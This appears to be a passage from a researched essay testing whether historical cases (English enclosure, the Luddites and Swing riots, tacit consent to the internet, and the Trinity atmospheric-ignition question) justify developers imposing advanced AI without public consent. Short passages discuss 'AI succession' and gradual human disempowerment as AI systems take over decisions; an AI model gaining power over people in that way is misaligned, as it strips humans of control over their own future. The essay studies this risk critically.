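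Enclosure had large effects, but they are hard to measure. Parishes that had already enclosed much of their land by agreement had less to gain from an act, so simply comparing parishes with and without one is misleading. Heldring and colleagues instead looked for differences that came from Parliament rather than the parish. They predicted whether a parish would enclose from how often petitions succeeded among nearby parishes that would probably have faced similar committees. They estimated that enclosure raised wheat yields by 45% and the Gini coefficient for land by 22 percentage points. The coefficient, which averaged 0.74, runs from 0, where all holdings are equal, to 1, where one person owns everything.

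The 45% applies only to parishes whose decision depended on their chances in Parliament. For parishes in general, Heldring and colleagues estimate an effect 75 to 78% smaller, which would be roughly a 10% gain. The economic historian Robert Allen had earlier found a gain of 1.9%. The rise in inequality is easier to believe, partly because its causes are plain. Enclosure cost at least £12 an acre, so a farmer with 20 acres could owe £240, almost five years' income, and some had to sell. A Cato Institute research brief (2023) reports that the number of small landowners in Northamptonshire fell by 21% in parishes that enclosed and did not change in the others. Most of the people whose agreement Parliament counted gained from enclosure, but many others lost.

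### What the machine-breakers wanted

Textile workers objected to machines well before anyone called them Luddites. In *A Petition Against Machinery by Yorkshire Cloth Workers*, which the Leeds Intelligencer printed in June 1786, they wrote that machines for preparing wool had put thousands of them out of work. A mid-sixteenth-century statute from the reign of Edward VI banned the gig mill, a machine that raised the nap on woollen cloth. Woollen workers asked Parliament to enforce such statutes, while factory owners called the laws archaic. According to Calderdale Council's *Calderdale history timeline 1800*, Parliament appointed committees in 1803 and 1806, then repealed the old laws in 1809. In 1808, it had rejected a bill to guarantee weavers a minimum wage.

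In March 1811, stocking knitters near Nottingham began smashing knitting frames in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. The movement spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire and lasted on and off until 1817. In *Writings of the Luddites*, Binfield (2004) shows that demands differed by region. The Nottingham knitters, who worked on frames themselves, objected to wide frames that produced cheap cloth for cutting and sewing into shoddy stockings, to employers who hired people without the seven-year apprenticeship the law required, and to falling pay. The croppers of Yorkshire, who trimmed cloth with shears weighing forty or fifty pounds, objected to the shearing frame itself because it could replace them. In Lancashire the main target was the steam loom. Binfield adds that machines were not the main threat to these workers, who also suffered from wartime limits on trade and high food prices.

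In a February 1812 letter reproduced in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?*, a Nottingham magistrate explained that the frame-breakers chiefly resented employers who paid less than the usual price. He added that they seldom stole, and that when one of them took some cloth, someone carefully returned it the next day. But the Luddites also imposed their will on people who had not agreed to it. Masked men broke five frames at George Ball's workshop in Lenton, although his workers certified that they were earning the full price and had no complaint. In Yorkshire, Luddites murdered a mill owner, William Horsfall.

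By February 1812 the Luddites had broken about a thousand machines. The government eventually sent some 13,000 troops, by EBSCO's figure, and asked Parliament to make frame-breaking punishable by death. The existing penalty was fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony. Opponents of the bill, among them the law reformer Sir Samuel Romilly, pointed out that the courts had not convicted any frame-breakers under the existing law, and asked for an inquiry into the causes of the unrest. The Commons approved the bill's second reading by 94 votes to 17, according to Hansard's *Frame Work Bill*.

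In the Lords, the poet Byron used his first speech to attack the bill, describing men "meagre with famine, sullen with despair". The Lord Chancellor replied, according to Hansard, that the rioters were mistaken about their own interests, because the new machinery worked to their advantage. The Earl of Lauderdale agreed on this point, and said that improvements in machinery increased the demand for labour within a very short time. Neither peer proposed asking the workers. Both relied on hypothetical consent, arguing in effect that workers who understood the economics would have welcomed the machines, so their actual refusal did not count.

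The bill became law. In January 1813 the authorities at York hanged three men for Horsfall's murder and, a week later, fourteen more for an attack on a mill and related crimes. Stocking knitters also tried lawful methods. According to The Victorian Web, a bill to ban the shoddy stockings failed in the Lords, and the trade society that textile workers then formed collapsed because the Combination Acts, which banned unions, made it illegal. A parliamentary committee that heard cotton workers' petitions had already refused to interfere with "the freedom of trade", partly because doing so would set a "pernicious precedent". Only Parliament could have authorized the new machines on agreed terms, and it had considered and rejected the terms workers proposed.

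### How long workers waited for the gains

Economic historians can check Lauderdale's "very short time". Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, compared output per worker with real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living). Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% but real wages rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of English workers in the 1840s.

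Other historians dispute both of the early figures. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, recalculated growth in output per worker as 39%. Estimates of wage growth range from 18%, using Allen's own cost-of-living index, to 35% (Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf) and 46.5% (Gregory Clark). Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the two highest estimates, and Allen had already rejected Clark's earlier figures, which also showed workers as the winners.

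Crafts also denies that workers' share of national income fell, putting it at about 56% in 1800 and 59% in 1840. This is compatible with slow growth in living standards, because British workers made things whose prices were falling, such as cotton cloth, but spent much of their pay on food and rent. A spinner's wage could keep up with the value of what the country produced and still buy little more bread. Crafts adds that in earlier centuries, such fast population growth would probably have lowered wages by about a quarter.

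A rise of 12% over sixty years is about 0.19% a year, or roughly 8% over a working life of forty years. Clark's figures imply a gain of about 29% over the same forty years. So Lauderdale may have been right about the average worker, though the improvement was slow even on the most favorable estimate. These averages don't measure what happened to a cropper whose trade disappeared.

### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830

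There is more direct evidence from the countryside that a machine harmed people and that they resisted it. Farm labourers spent much of the winter threshing, or beating grain from the stalk with a flail, and this work could provide up to half their winter income. A horse-driven threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-driven one about ten times. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began a wave of riots named after another mythical leader, Captain Swing. More than 3,000 incidents followed across 45 counties, including attacks on 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone.

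Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether the machines caused the riots. They located machines using newspaper advertisements from 1800 to 1830 and farming surveys, then compared their locations with records of unrest in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6% of parishes without a recorded machine and 26.1% of those with one.

That difference could have arisen for other reasons. For example, farmers might have avoided buying machines where they feared trouble, which would hide part of the effect. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type to isolate the effect of the machines. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, so parishes with clay soils had fewer machines for a reason unrelated to their labourers' mood. These parishes were about as peaceful as others before 1830 but had markedly fewer riots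 once the unrest began.

On this method, each additional recorded machine led to about 6.5 more riots, against about 0.4 in the simple comparison. The records missed most machines, which helps explain why the larger number looks implausible next to an average of only 0.3 riots per parish. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, only 36 of which had advertised one. If the records included one machine in nine everywhere, the effect would be about 0.7 riots for each real machine. The evidence that machines led to more riots is stronger than the evidence for how many more.

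Two further comparisons suggest why some labourers rioted and others did not. In parishes closer to manufacturing towns, where a man out of work could look for a job in a mill, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong. The link was stronger in districts that had enclosed more of their land, where labourers could not fall back on keeping a cow on the common. Both comparisons are simple correlations, but they fit the idea that people put up with an imposed change more readily when they can leave.

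The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, most of which the authorities did not carry out. The rioters may still have achieved something. A 2017 working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that farmers in the affected areas adopted new technology more slowly for decades, though this finding is not in the published article. Caprettini and Voth also cite research by Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck linking the riots to the political reforms that followed.

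### How workers changed the terms

Correction after the fact means that people affected by an imposed change repair it later, through protest, votes, law or compensation. In Britain, correcting industrialization this way took about a century.

Parliament protected children first. It had passed weak laws on mill work in 1802 and 1819, but the Factory Act of 1833 was the first with paid inspectors to enforce it. The Act barred children under nine from most textile mills and limited those under thirteen to nine hours a day. In 1842 Parliament banned all women and girls, and boys under ten, from working underground in mines. The Ten Hours Act of 1847 limited the working day for women and teenagers in textile mills, and in practice this often shortened the day for men too. In 1867 Parliament extended regulation to many other industries.

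Unions took longer to become legal. Parliament had banned them in 1799 and 1800, lifted the ban in 1824, and restricted them again a year later after a wave of strikes. In 1834 a court transported six farm labourers from Tolpuddle in Dorset for swearing an oath when they formed a union. According to *The Luddites and the Combination Acts* (Marxists Internet Archive), an act of 1859 allowed peaceful picketing and the Trade Union Act of 1871 gave unions legal recognition. Parliament took back much of the right to picket in a companion law of 1871, then restored it in 1875.

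The right to vote widened in stages. The Reform Act of 1832 extended the vote mainly to middle-class men. Many working men in towns gained it in 1867, and the secret ballot, introduced in 1872, made it harder for employers and landlords to punish them for how they voted. Farm labourers gained the vote in 1884. In 1918 Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and most women over 30, and in 1928 it allowed women to vote on the same terms as men.

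Workers could bring about these changes because they were still there and employers needed them. Strikes had force because no mill could run without spinners, even though its owner could dismiss any one of them. AI might remove this leverage. The authorities hanged seventeen men at York, but doing the same in every textile town would have destroyed the industry they wanted to protect. Once working men could vote, politicians had to compete for their support, which probably helps explain why Parliament settled the law on picketing within a decade.

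Leverage does not explain everything, though. The children protected in 1833 could not vote and had little power to strike. Mill workers campaigned for them, as did Anglican Tories such as Lord Ashley and Richard Oastler, some of whom disliked the manufacturers for their own reasons. Allen attributes the recovery in wages after 1840 mainly to investment, so reformers should not get all the credit for it. High profits paid for new machinery and buildings, and once there was enough capital to match the new technology, wages rose with productivity. Workers could share in growth partly because employers still needed more of them, and some of the gain might have come without new laws.

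### The people for whom correction came too late

This history is poor consolation to those who suffered most, because many people died before the reforms that might have helped them. A stocking knitter who was 25 when the frame-breaking began would have been 81 when working men in towns gained the vote. A labourer who broke a threshing machine at 25 in 1830 would have been 79 when farm workers gained it. Thompson argued that the handloom weavers, once a large part of the working class, vanished because no one replaced those who died, and that hardship killed some of them early. Other historians contest this, as the Open University's *'Alas Poor Weavers'* notes, but the long wait for reform doesn't depend on who is right.

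Compensation has to reach the person who suffered the loss. If a railway company demolishes a man's house and fifty years later gives his grandson a free season ticket, it has not paid for the house. The British working class survived and won the vote, but that did not compensate the weavers, just as taller people in the Iron Age did not compensate the stunted children of early farmers. Most Britons in 1918 would presumably have chosen to keep industry, but they could not waive compensation owed to the weavers. The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that later correction made the original imposition fair.

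Survival also mattered because it let reform stop some of the harm. An eight-year-old in 1834 could stay out of the mill that her older sister had entered at the same age. Some victims also lived to benefit. A boy who started in a cotton mill at nine in 1840 was 36 when working men in towns got the vote, and could help choose the MPs who legalized his union. Parents who had lost their trade could still fight for their children's prospects, which many cared about at least as much. The end of a whole people would remove all these possibilities, even for those who had suffered no wrong before it.

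Britain's record after the Luddites suggests that it could have given workers a say over the terms of industrialization without giving up industrialization itself. Parliament later accepted unions and limits on working hours, which it had once treated as dangerous interference with trade, and output per worker kept growing as it did so. A defender of the precedent argument might answer that Parliament was right to refuse the Luddites, because a veto for every threatened trade would have kept Britain poor. A veto for the croppers might have been costly, but most of what the Nottingham knitters wanted was less drastic: the old rates of pay, trained workers and a ban on shoddy goods. Some of the knitters' demands might have raised prices or slowed exports during a war, and nobody can say by how much.

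## The internet: whether using a technology amounts to consenting to it

Of all the past technological changes, the internet looks most like something humanity agreed to, because most people brought it into their own homes and paid for it. The Luddites, by contrast, fought machines that their employers had installed.

A small number of officials made the early decisions. The US Defense Department paid for ARPANET, which connected its first computers in 1969. From the mid-1980s the National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that funds research, paid for the main American network, or backbone, and barred ordinary commercial traffic from it. In 1992 Congress let the agency open the network more freely to other uses, and in April 1995 the NSF shut down its backbone and left commercial carriers to run the main networks. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 included a provision, known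 as Section 230, that shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post.

American legislators therefore authorized important parts of the change, much as Parliament had authorized enclosure. But they answered only to American voters, most of whom had never been online, and nobody could have voted on social media, which did not exist yet.

### The claim that users have agreed

The latest estimate from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, ITU (2026), is that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of humanity, use the internet. If using it counts as tacit consent (agreement that others infer from conduct), most of the species has consented:

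1. Anyone who uses something that she could have declined has agreed to it.
2. The 6.3 billion people who use the internet could have declined it.
3. Therefore they have agreed to it.

If people consented to the internet by using it, then it is not a precedent for introducing a technology without consent. But a defender of AI developers can apply the same reasoning directly to AI, and say that people are consenting to it as they start using it.

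About 2 billion people do not use the internet, and many of them probably didn't choose to stay offline. In high-income countries 93% of people use it, against 32% in low-income countries. In the least developed countries a basic mobile data plan typically costs 6.1% of average income, so many people presumably can't afford one. When people have no real chance to join, or no real chance to stay away, whether they use the internet is poor evidence of whether they consent to it.

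### Locke's traveller and Hume's ship

John Locke faced a similar problem in justifying government, since most people have never agreed to be governed. In his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), he answered that anyone who uses any part of a government's territory tacitly consents to obey its laws, whether he owns land there, rents a room for a week or merely travels on the highway.

David Hume replied in the essay *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave his country. Hume compared him to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep, and who does not freely consent to the captain's authority by staying, since he could leave only by jumping into the ocean and drowning.

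Hume accepted tacit consent in some cases. He thought the truest case was a foreigner who knew a country's ruler and laws before settling there. He argued that staying in a country implies consent only when a person thinks the matter depends on his choice.

A man who bought a modem in 1996 resembles Hume's settler. He still had a bank branch, a travel agent and a printed newspaper, and could cancel after a month without losing much. A girl born in 2008 is more like the passenger. By the time she was fourteen, her teachers set homework online, her friends made weekend plans in group chats, and local shops took applications for Saturday jobs through their websites. ITU's head, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, says that being offline now means being "shut out of countless opportunities, from education to employment". She was arguing for wider access, and her remark supports that, but it is also a reason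 to doubt premise 2. The more a person would lose by refusing a technology, the weaker her use of it is as evidence that she agrees to it.

A defender might answer that users don't just keep using the internet but also click "I agree". Dash (2025), in *The Internet of Consent*, complains that consent "doesn't exist on the modern internet", since people don't read the terms, and companies track them across websites and train AI on their work without asking. That is too sweeping, as some people read the terms and some decline cookies. But even careful readers agree only to what a company may do with their accounts and data, so someone can accept Instagram's terms without agreeing that Instagram should exist.

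### What students would pay for everyone to leave

Wanting to use a product is different from wanting it to exist. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) asked more than 1,000 American college students about both. They asked how much a student would want to be paid to deactivate her TikTok or Instagram account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. They also asked what it would be worth to her if the other students deactivated theirs too. The answers could earn or cost the students real money, which gave them a reason to be truthful.

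According to a brief on an early version of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, students wanted an average of $59 to quit TikTok by themselves and $47 to quit Instagram. To have everyone quit, themselves included, they were willing to pay an average of $28 for TikTok and $10 for Instagram.

It may seem contradictory to demand $59 for giving up an app and also offer $28 to be rid of it. But the two questions compare different situations. Take a student whose answers match the TikTok averages. Let A be what a month is worth to her in dollars if everyone uses TikTok, B what it is worth if everyone but her uses it, and C what it is worth if nobody does. Then

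A − B = 59 and C − A = 28, so C − B = 87.

The TikTok user would most like a month in which nobody has the app, and would least like to be the only one without it. She is $28 worse off than she would be if nobody had TikTok, but she keeps using it because quitting alone would make her another $59 worse off, or $87 in all.

A student's use of TikTok shows only that she prefers being on it to being off it while other people use it. It doesn't show that she consents to TikTok's existence, because she might prefer that nobody had it, and she cannot bring that about by herself. Economists' usual measure of what a product is worth to consumers has the same limitation, since it takes other people's use as given. By that measure, TikTok and Instagram both benefited the students whom Bursztyn and colleagues studied. Once the researchers counted the harm that each app did to people who were not on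 it, both apps made students worse off on average.

Students disagreed with one another, however. Tech and Social Cohesion's *I'll pay money to get rid of social media*, citing the 2024 version of the paper, reports that 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were worse off because the platforms existed. The earlier brief gave 64% and 48%. If the active users in the sample had voted in their own interests, they would have abolished TikTok and narrowly kept Instagram, though nearly all would have continued using either app for as long as their friends did.

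College students may depend on these apps more than most people, because so much of campus life is organized through them. Four weeks without TikTok is different from a world that never had it, where some other company would probably have sold something similar. The result is also weak evidence about email or online maps, which may be worth having even if nobody else has them. But a general rule that using a product implies consenting to it fails if even one popular product has many users who would rather it did not exist.

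What people post may be as misleading about what they want as the fact that they post at all. *Strategic Expression, Popularity Traps, and Welfare in Social Media* (2026) sets out a mathematical model in which some people post a more popular opinion than the one they hold. Each of them gains from this, but together they make their real opinion disappear from the platform. On heated topics, they then see so much they disagree with that they would have been better off if people had posted honestly. If real users behave like this, someone could read all their posts and still misjudge what they want.

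### Young people who would rather have no internet

*Half of young people want to grow up in a world without internet* (2025), a press release from BSI, the UK's national standards body, describes a survey of 1,293 Britons between the ages of 16 and 21, of whom 47% would rather spend their youth in a world where the internet did not exist. BSI's full report (2025) puts the total at 46%, with 52% of young women and 40% of young men. Half of the respondents also thought a social media curfew would improve their lives.

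The sociologist Carrigan (2025) could not find out how BSI had recruited its respondents, so they may not be typical of young Britons. Their answers also had no consequences for them, unlike those in the TikTok experiment. A 19-year-old who wishes she had grown up offline might answer differently if she had to give up her maps, online banking and contact with her long-distance boyfriend. More than half of the respondents did not choose the world without the internet, even though they would have lost nothing by choosing it. Still, nearly all young Britons use the internet, and if almost half of them would rather have grown up without it, their use is a bad measure of their approval.

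### What users can still refuse

The case for consent is stronger for internet users than for the passenger in Hume's example, who was carried aboard a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea and drowning. People joined the internet gradually over three decades, and most could first see what it had done for someone they knew. Many tried a service, disliked it and stopped. A student who would give up TikTok for a month in exchange for $59 can also leave far more easily than Hume's passenger.

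People can also refuse parts of the internet and keep the rest. A woman can bank online, ignore Instagram and leave her phone in a drawer on Sundays. Amish congregations in the United States decide together which technologies to allow, and many keep the internet out of the home. An Amish teenager without TikTok has friends who don't use it either, so she avoids most of the exclusion that keeps college students on the app. But her consent may be no freer than the students', because her elders made the rule.

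Legislators have also changed the terms of internet use since the 1990s. Under the European Union's data protection law, in force since 2018, a company that relies on a person's consent to use her data must get that consent through a clear action on her part. Silence or a pre-ticked box does not count, so the law rejects tacit consent for this purpose. In Britain, YouthLink Scotland's *Half of Young People Want to Grow Up in a World Without Internet* mentions new rules from the regulator Ofcom to protect young people from online harm, and politicians' interest in keeping them off addictive apps in the evenings. Australia went further, and in December 2025 began requiring the main social media platforms to keep children under 16 from having accounts. If such a law works, it can move a whole age group off a platform at once, which no child could do by herself. If many children get round it,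 those who obey may be left out.

A defender can fairly say that many people consented to particular services, and that elected governments have since exercised some authority over the rest. This record is better than industrialization's, in which Parliament heard the workers' terms and refused them. The internet's record depended on people being able to try the technology, stop using parts of it and vote on it later.

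### Using a chatbot and agreeing to superhuman AI

ChatGPT had 100 million users two months after its release. In an October 2024 article, Vox senior reporter Sigal Samuel disagreed with people who take such figures as proof that the public consents to what AI companies are doing. Samuel argued that consent ordinarily means informed consent, and that much of the public does not know the downsides of AI systems, including how much energy they use. Samuel added that people often adopt technologies they would rather avoid because they fear falling behind at work, and gave the example of staying on X only because journalists are expected to be there.

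The example about energy is weak. Ignorance undermines consent when it concerns what a person is agreeing to or what may happen to her, and an AI company's energy use is usually neither. A diner can agree to pay for dinner without knowing the restaurant's gas bill. The point about pressure at work is stronger, and the TikTok experiment supports it.

Samuel's most important argument is that agreeing to use a particular AI system does not mean agreeing to the project of building a machine that surpasses humans in general. This would hold even if every user were well informed and free to stop. Samuel was enthusiastic about AI that does a specific job, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, and cited polls in which most Americans did not want the more general kind.

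Even if a user's subscription helps pay for the larger project, customers do not usually authorize whatever a company does with their money. A carmaker that builds a factory beside a village cannot justify the noise to the villagers by saying that its customers agreed to it. Locke's theory does not show that users consent to the larger project either. He thought that someone walking along a highway consents to obey the laws while on the road, but he denied that this makes the traveller a member of the society. Users also cannot consent for anyone else, and AI succession would replace the 2 billion people who are offline, most of whom have probably never used a chatbot.

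Use is harder to separate from the larger outcome if humans lose power gradually. Suppose managers let AI systems make more and more of their decisions because their competitors do, until hardly anyone still influences how the economy runs. Nobody would have forced them, so a defender could say they had agreed to their own disempowerment one decision at a time. But each manager would have shown only that she preferred using AI to being the only one without it. Like the students who stayed on TikTok, she might have paid to have everyone stop.

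## The first atomic bomb test: a few people accepting a risk for everyone

The US Army exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in a test code-named Trinity. Nobody could opt out of the test the way a student who dislikes TikTok can delete it. Three years earlier, some of the physicists who worked on the bomb had asked whether it might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. They decided that it would not, and went ahead without asking the rest of the world.

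The Trinity test is the nearest precedent for a small group knowingly accepting some chance of ending humanity. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes an OpenAI researcher who fears that competition with China will push AI developers into excessive risks. The researcher compares these developers to the scientists who tested the bomb although they thought it might ignite the air. The post objects that the scientists had already ruled this out. This matters because a defender of the precedent argument can cite Trinity only if the physicists accepted a chance of extinction and were entitled to do so.

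### How a bomb might have ignited the air

In July 1942 about eight physicists met at Berkeley to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski among them. The bomb would work by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium. Teller was already thinking about a larger weapon in which a fission explosion would start fusion, the joining of light nuclei. He pointed out that air is mostly nitrogen and nitrogen nuclei can fuse too. If the explosion made the air hot enough, the nitrogen might fuse and heat the air next to it, which would fuse in turn, until the reaction spread around the planet.

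Whether it could spread depends on how fast the hot air loses energy. Fusion throws out fast nuclei, which collide with their neighbours and keep them hot. But the nuclei also pass energy to electrons, which give it off as X-rays, and most of the X-rays escape because air is transparent to them. Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out this argument in a secret report, LA-602, which they finished in August 1946. They compared the two rates in a ratio that they called the safety factor:

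safety factor = energy radiated per second / energy produced per second

If the ratio is above 1, the air cools and the reaction dies out. If it is below 1, the reaction could spread.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They supposed that any two nuclei that collided hard enough would fuse, and that each fusion would release 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), more than many of the possible reactions would. Even then, the safety factor, the ratio of the energy the air would lose to the energy it would gain from fusion, fell only to about 1.6, just beyond a temperature of 10 MeV (more than 100 billion degrees), according to Wiescher, in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*.

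The small margin of 1.6 applies to conditions that the bomb could not come close to creating, although Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called the decline in the safety factor "disquieting". The air around a nuclear explosion reaches only a few million degrees, according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024). The bomb would also have had to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius, because the particles from each fusion travel that far before they give up their energy. The LessWrong post estimates that the Trinity bomb fell short of this by a factor of about 100 million.

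The three physicists still left open a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way. They recommended further work because their argument was complex and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations".

### What the physicists knew in July 1945

LA-602 came out thirteen months after Trinity, but the physicists at the test had earlier versions of its argument. Bethe, who later led the theorists at Los Alamos, worked on the problem in 1942 and found ignition "just incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in an interview in Horgan (2023), *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*. Meanwhile, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the project's future scientific director, took a train to see Arthur Compton, who headed its Chicago laboratory. Compton later wrote that both believed that experiments were needed to confirm that the air would not ignite. At Los Alamos, Konopinski made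 a fuller calculation and demonstrated that ignition could not happen, according to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), a history of the test. He did this before anyone had measured the nitrogen reaction itself.

Accounts of how sure the scientists felt differ somewhat. Bethe told Horgan in 1991 that at Trinity he worried only that the bomb might fail to go off. Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the test would destroy the world. James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior adviser to the project, saw the flash last longer than he expected and briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire. In October 1945 Teller wrote to Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because in July they had been extrapolating further from known facts. But Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, which gave him a motive to draw that contrast.

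Soon after the war, Bethe told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", Time reported, but later in life he called it impossible. In a comment that Horgan published, the historian Alex Wellerstein said he suspected that Bethe had grown tired of the subject and played down the concern that lingered in 1945. But Wellerstein doesn't think the scientists expected a catastrophe.

Later work supported Bethe's conclusion about the physics. Experimenters at Oak Ridge measured the reaction in the 1950s, and Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen fuses less readily than LA-602 assumed. In 1951, before the first full hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked a group under the physicist Gregory Breit to redo the analysis, and it reached essentially the same conclusion. In the 1970s, scientists at the Livermore laboratory worked out what it would take to start such a reaction on Earth.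 The oceans would need twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and the bomb would have to be larger than anyone could imagine building. The danger was never real, but in July 1945 the physicists had a strong theoretical argument without the measurements that later confirmed it.

### Compton's three in a million

People often say that the scientists accepted a three-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The figure comes from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly*, a newspaper supplement, by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. In her account, Compton had decided that the project should go ahead only if the calculated chance was below three in a million. He supposedly added that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

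There are good reasons to distrust this account. In *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (Nautilus, 2023), the science writer Philip Ball questions how much of the interview took place, since many of the quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. According to Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and insisted that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities". Bethe also said that Compton had never seen the calculations. The number also varies between accounts, and Horgan gives it as one in three million. At best, it is one man's memory, fourteen years after the test, of the risk he would have tolerated, rather than an estimate of the risk the physicists took.

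Suppose the limit on acceptable risk had been a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk at that limit would have meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths (2.3 billion × 0.000003). The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed at least 150,000 people. A general who counted only expected deaths, and who believed the new weapon would shorten the war by even a few weeks, might have thought the risk well worth taking.

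But that count includes only people who were already alive. Ord points out in *The Precipice* that the Earth should remain habitable long enough for millions of future generations. Counting just 1,000 of those generations, at 2.3 billion people each, raises the expected loss to about 7 million lives. Whether it is a loss when people never come to exist is disputed, but anyone who thinks it is will find 7,000 far too low.

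The count also assumes that the physicists made no mistake. Suppose there was one chance in 1,000 that their argument contained a serious error, and one chance in 100 that the air would ignite if it did. These odds are invented, but they would add ten in a million to the risk, more than three times Compton's limit. Bomb designers sometimes made serious errors. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the Bravo hydrogen bomb test in 1954 yielded fifteen megatons instead of the expected six, largely because the designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react. Konopinski and his colleagues exaggerated the known dangers, but doing so gives less protection against a process that nobody has thought of.

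The figure of 7,000 also doesn't show that almost certainly no one would die, but that otherwise everyone would, including anyone who might have objected. In March 1946, before an underwater bomb test, the Nobel laureate Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe with a similar worry about the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but wrote that to an outsider the case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked exceedingly weak.

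### Who was asked

According to Ord (2022), *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the American bomb project employed about a thousandth of the country's population at its peak. Most of those people did not know what they were making. President Roosevelt had approved the project, and a few leaders in Congress got its budget passed without telling most of their colleagues what the money was for. The bomb therefore had limited authorization, but there seems to be no record of anyone asking Roosevelt or his successor, Harry Truman, to weigh the risk of igniting the atmosphere. Even after the war, officials did not directly tell the Oak Ridge experimenters why they wanted the nitrogen reaction measured.

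Some of the project's scientists thought more people should have a say over the bomb. In June 1945 a committee in Chicago under the physicist James Franck wrote the Franck Report. Its members called themselves "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" of which the rest of mankind was unaware (reprinted by the art gallery GRIMM). They meant the political dangers of atomic weapons, above all an arms race, not the risk of igniting the atmosphere. They urged the government to demonstrate the bomb to other countries in a desert or on a barren island before using it on Japan. After that, they thought, the United States might use it if the United Nations and the American public approved. Four senior scientists who advised the government, including Compton and Oppenheimer, replied that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

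Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee who had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, then organized a petition to Truman. The final version had 70 signatures and was dated 17 July, the day after Trinity. The signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the project, held the petition back, and Truman probably never saw it. Neither Franck's committee nor Szilard's signers asked the army to cancel the test, but their efforts show that people in 1945 could imagine seeking wider approval for a secret weapon during a war.

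Nobody asked the ranchers and villagers downwind of the test site for their approval. Groves wanted to test the bomb on 16 July so that Truman would know the result as he began negotiating with Britain and the Soviet Union at Potsdam. When a storm arrived that night, the planners had to decide whether to wait. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* explains that a delay would make the test much safer, but that more local people would be awake and might see it. The planners waited about an hour and a half. Fallout then drifted over people the army had not warned, and the army told the press that an ammunition store had blown up.

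### Compensation after eighty years

Downwind families could at least seek redress, though it took decades. In 1990 Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act, which paid people who developed certain illnesses after exposure to American nuclear tests or work in uranium mines. The act left out the people near Trinity, and KNAU's *Federal program to compensate downwinders expires after Congress fails to renew it* (2024) reports that they were still excluded when it lapsed in June 2024.

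In 2025, Congress revived and expanded the act as part of a large tax and spending bill, which the Senate passed 51 to 50, according to Kimball (2025), in *Republican Spending Bill Revives Program for Radiation Victims*. Axios' *Trinity Test-area residents to finally get reparations 80 years later* (2025) reports that the law covers Trinity's victims for the first time. Eligible people can receive a single payment of $100,000. New Mexicans qualify with a year's residence between 1944 and 1962, while the period for other states begins in 1951, according to Digital Journal's *RECA Reauthorized*.

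Tina Cordova, a cancer survivor who founded a group for people exposed to Trinity's fallout, told the Albuquerque Journal that tens of thousands of New Mexicans might qualify. Nobody knows the number, she said, because the government "has never, ever assessed the damage". Someone who was 20 at the time of the test would have been about 100 when the law passed. Relatives can claim on behalf of the dead, but this doesn't help the person who fell ill, just as later reforms didn't help the handloom weavers. In July 2026, members of Congress from both parties said they would try to include more communities, Lohmann reported for Source New Mexico. A bill followed in August.

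### How far Trinity supports the precedent argument

The atmospheric ignition that Teller feared would have been as bad as the deadliest grade of AI succession. That makes Trinity a closer comparison than farming or the internet, but a defender of the precedent argument would find it hard to use. If the physicists had good grounds for thinking ignition impossible, they did not knowingly impose a real chance of extinction on anybody, so Trinity is no precedent for doing so. If they were seriously unsure, it is a precedent for a gamble that few people would now call permissible.

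Compton's limit doesn't help the defender either, even if he really set one. Barnett would accept a percentage point of extinction risk to avoid a ten-year delay, which is more than 3,000 times the risk Compton's limit allowed.

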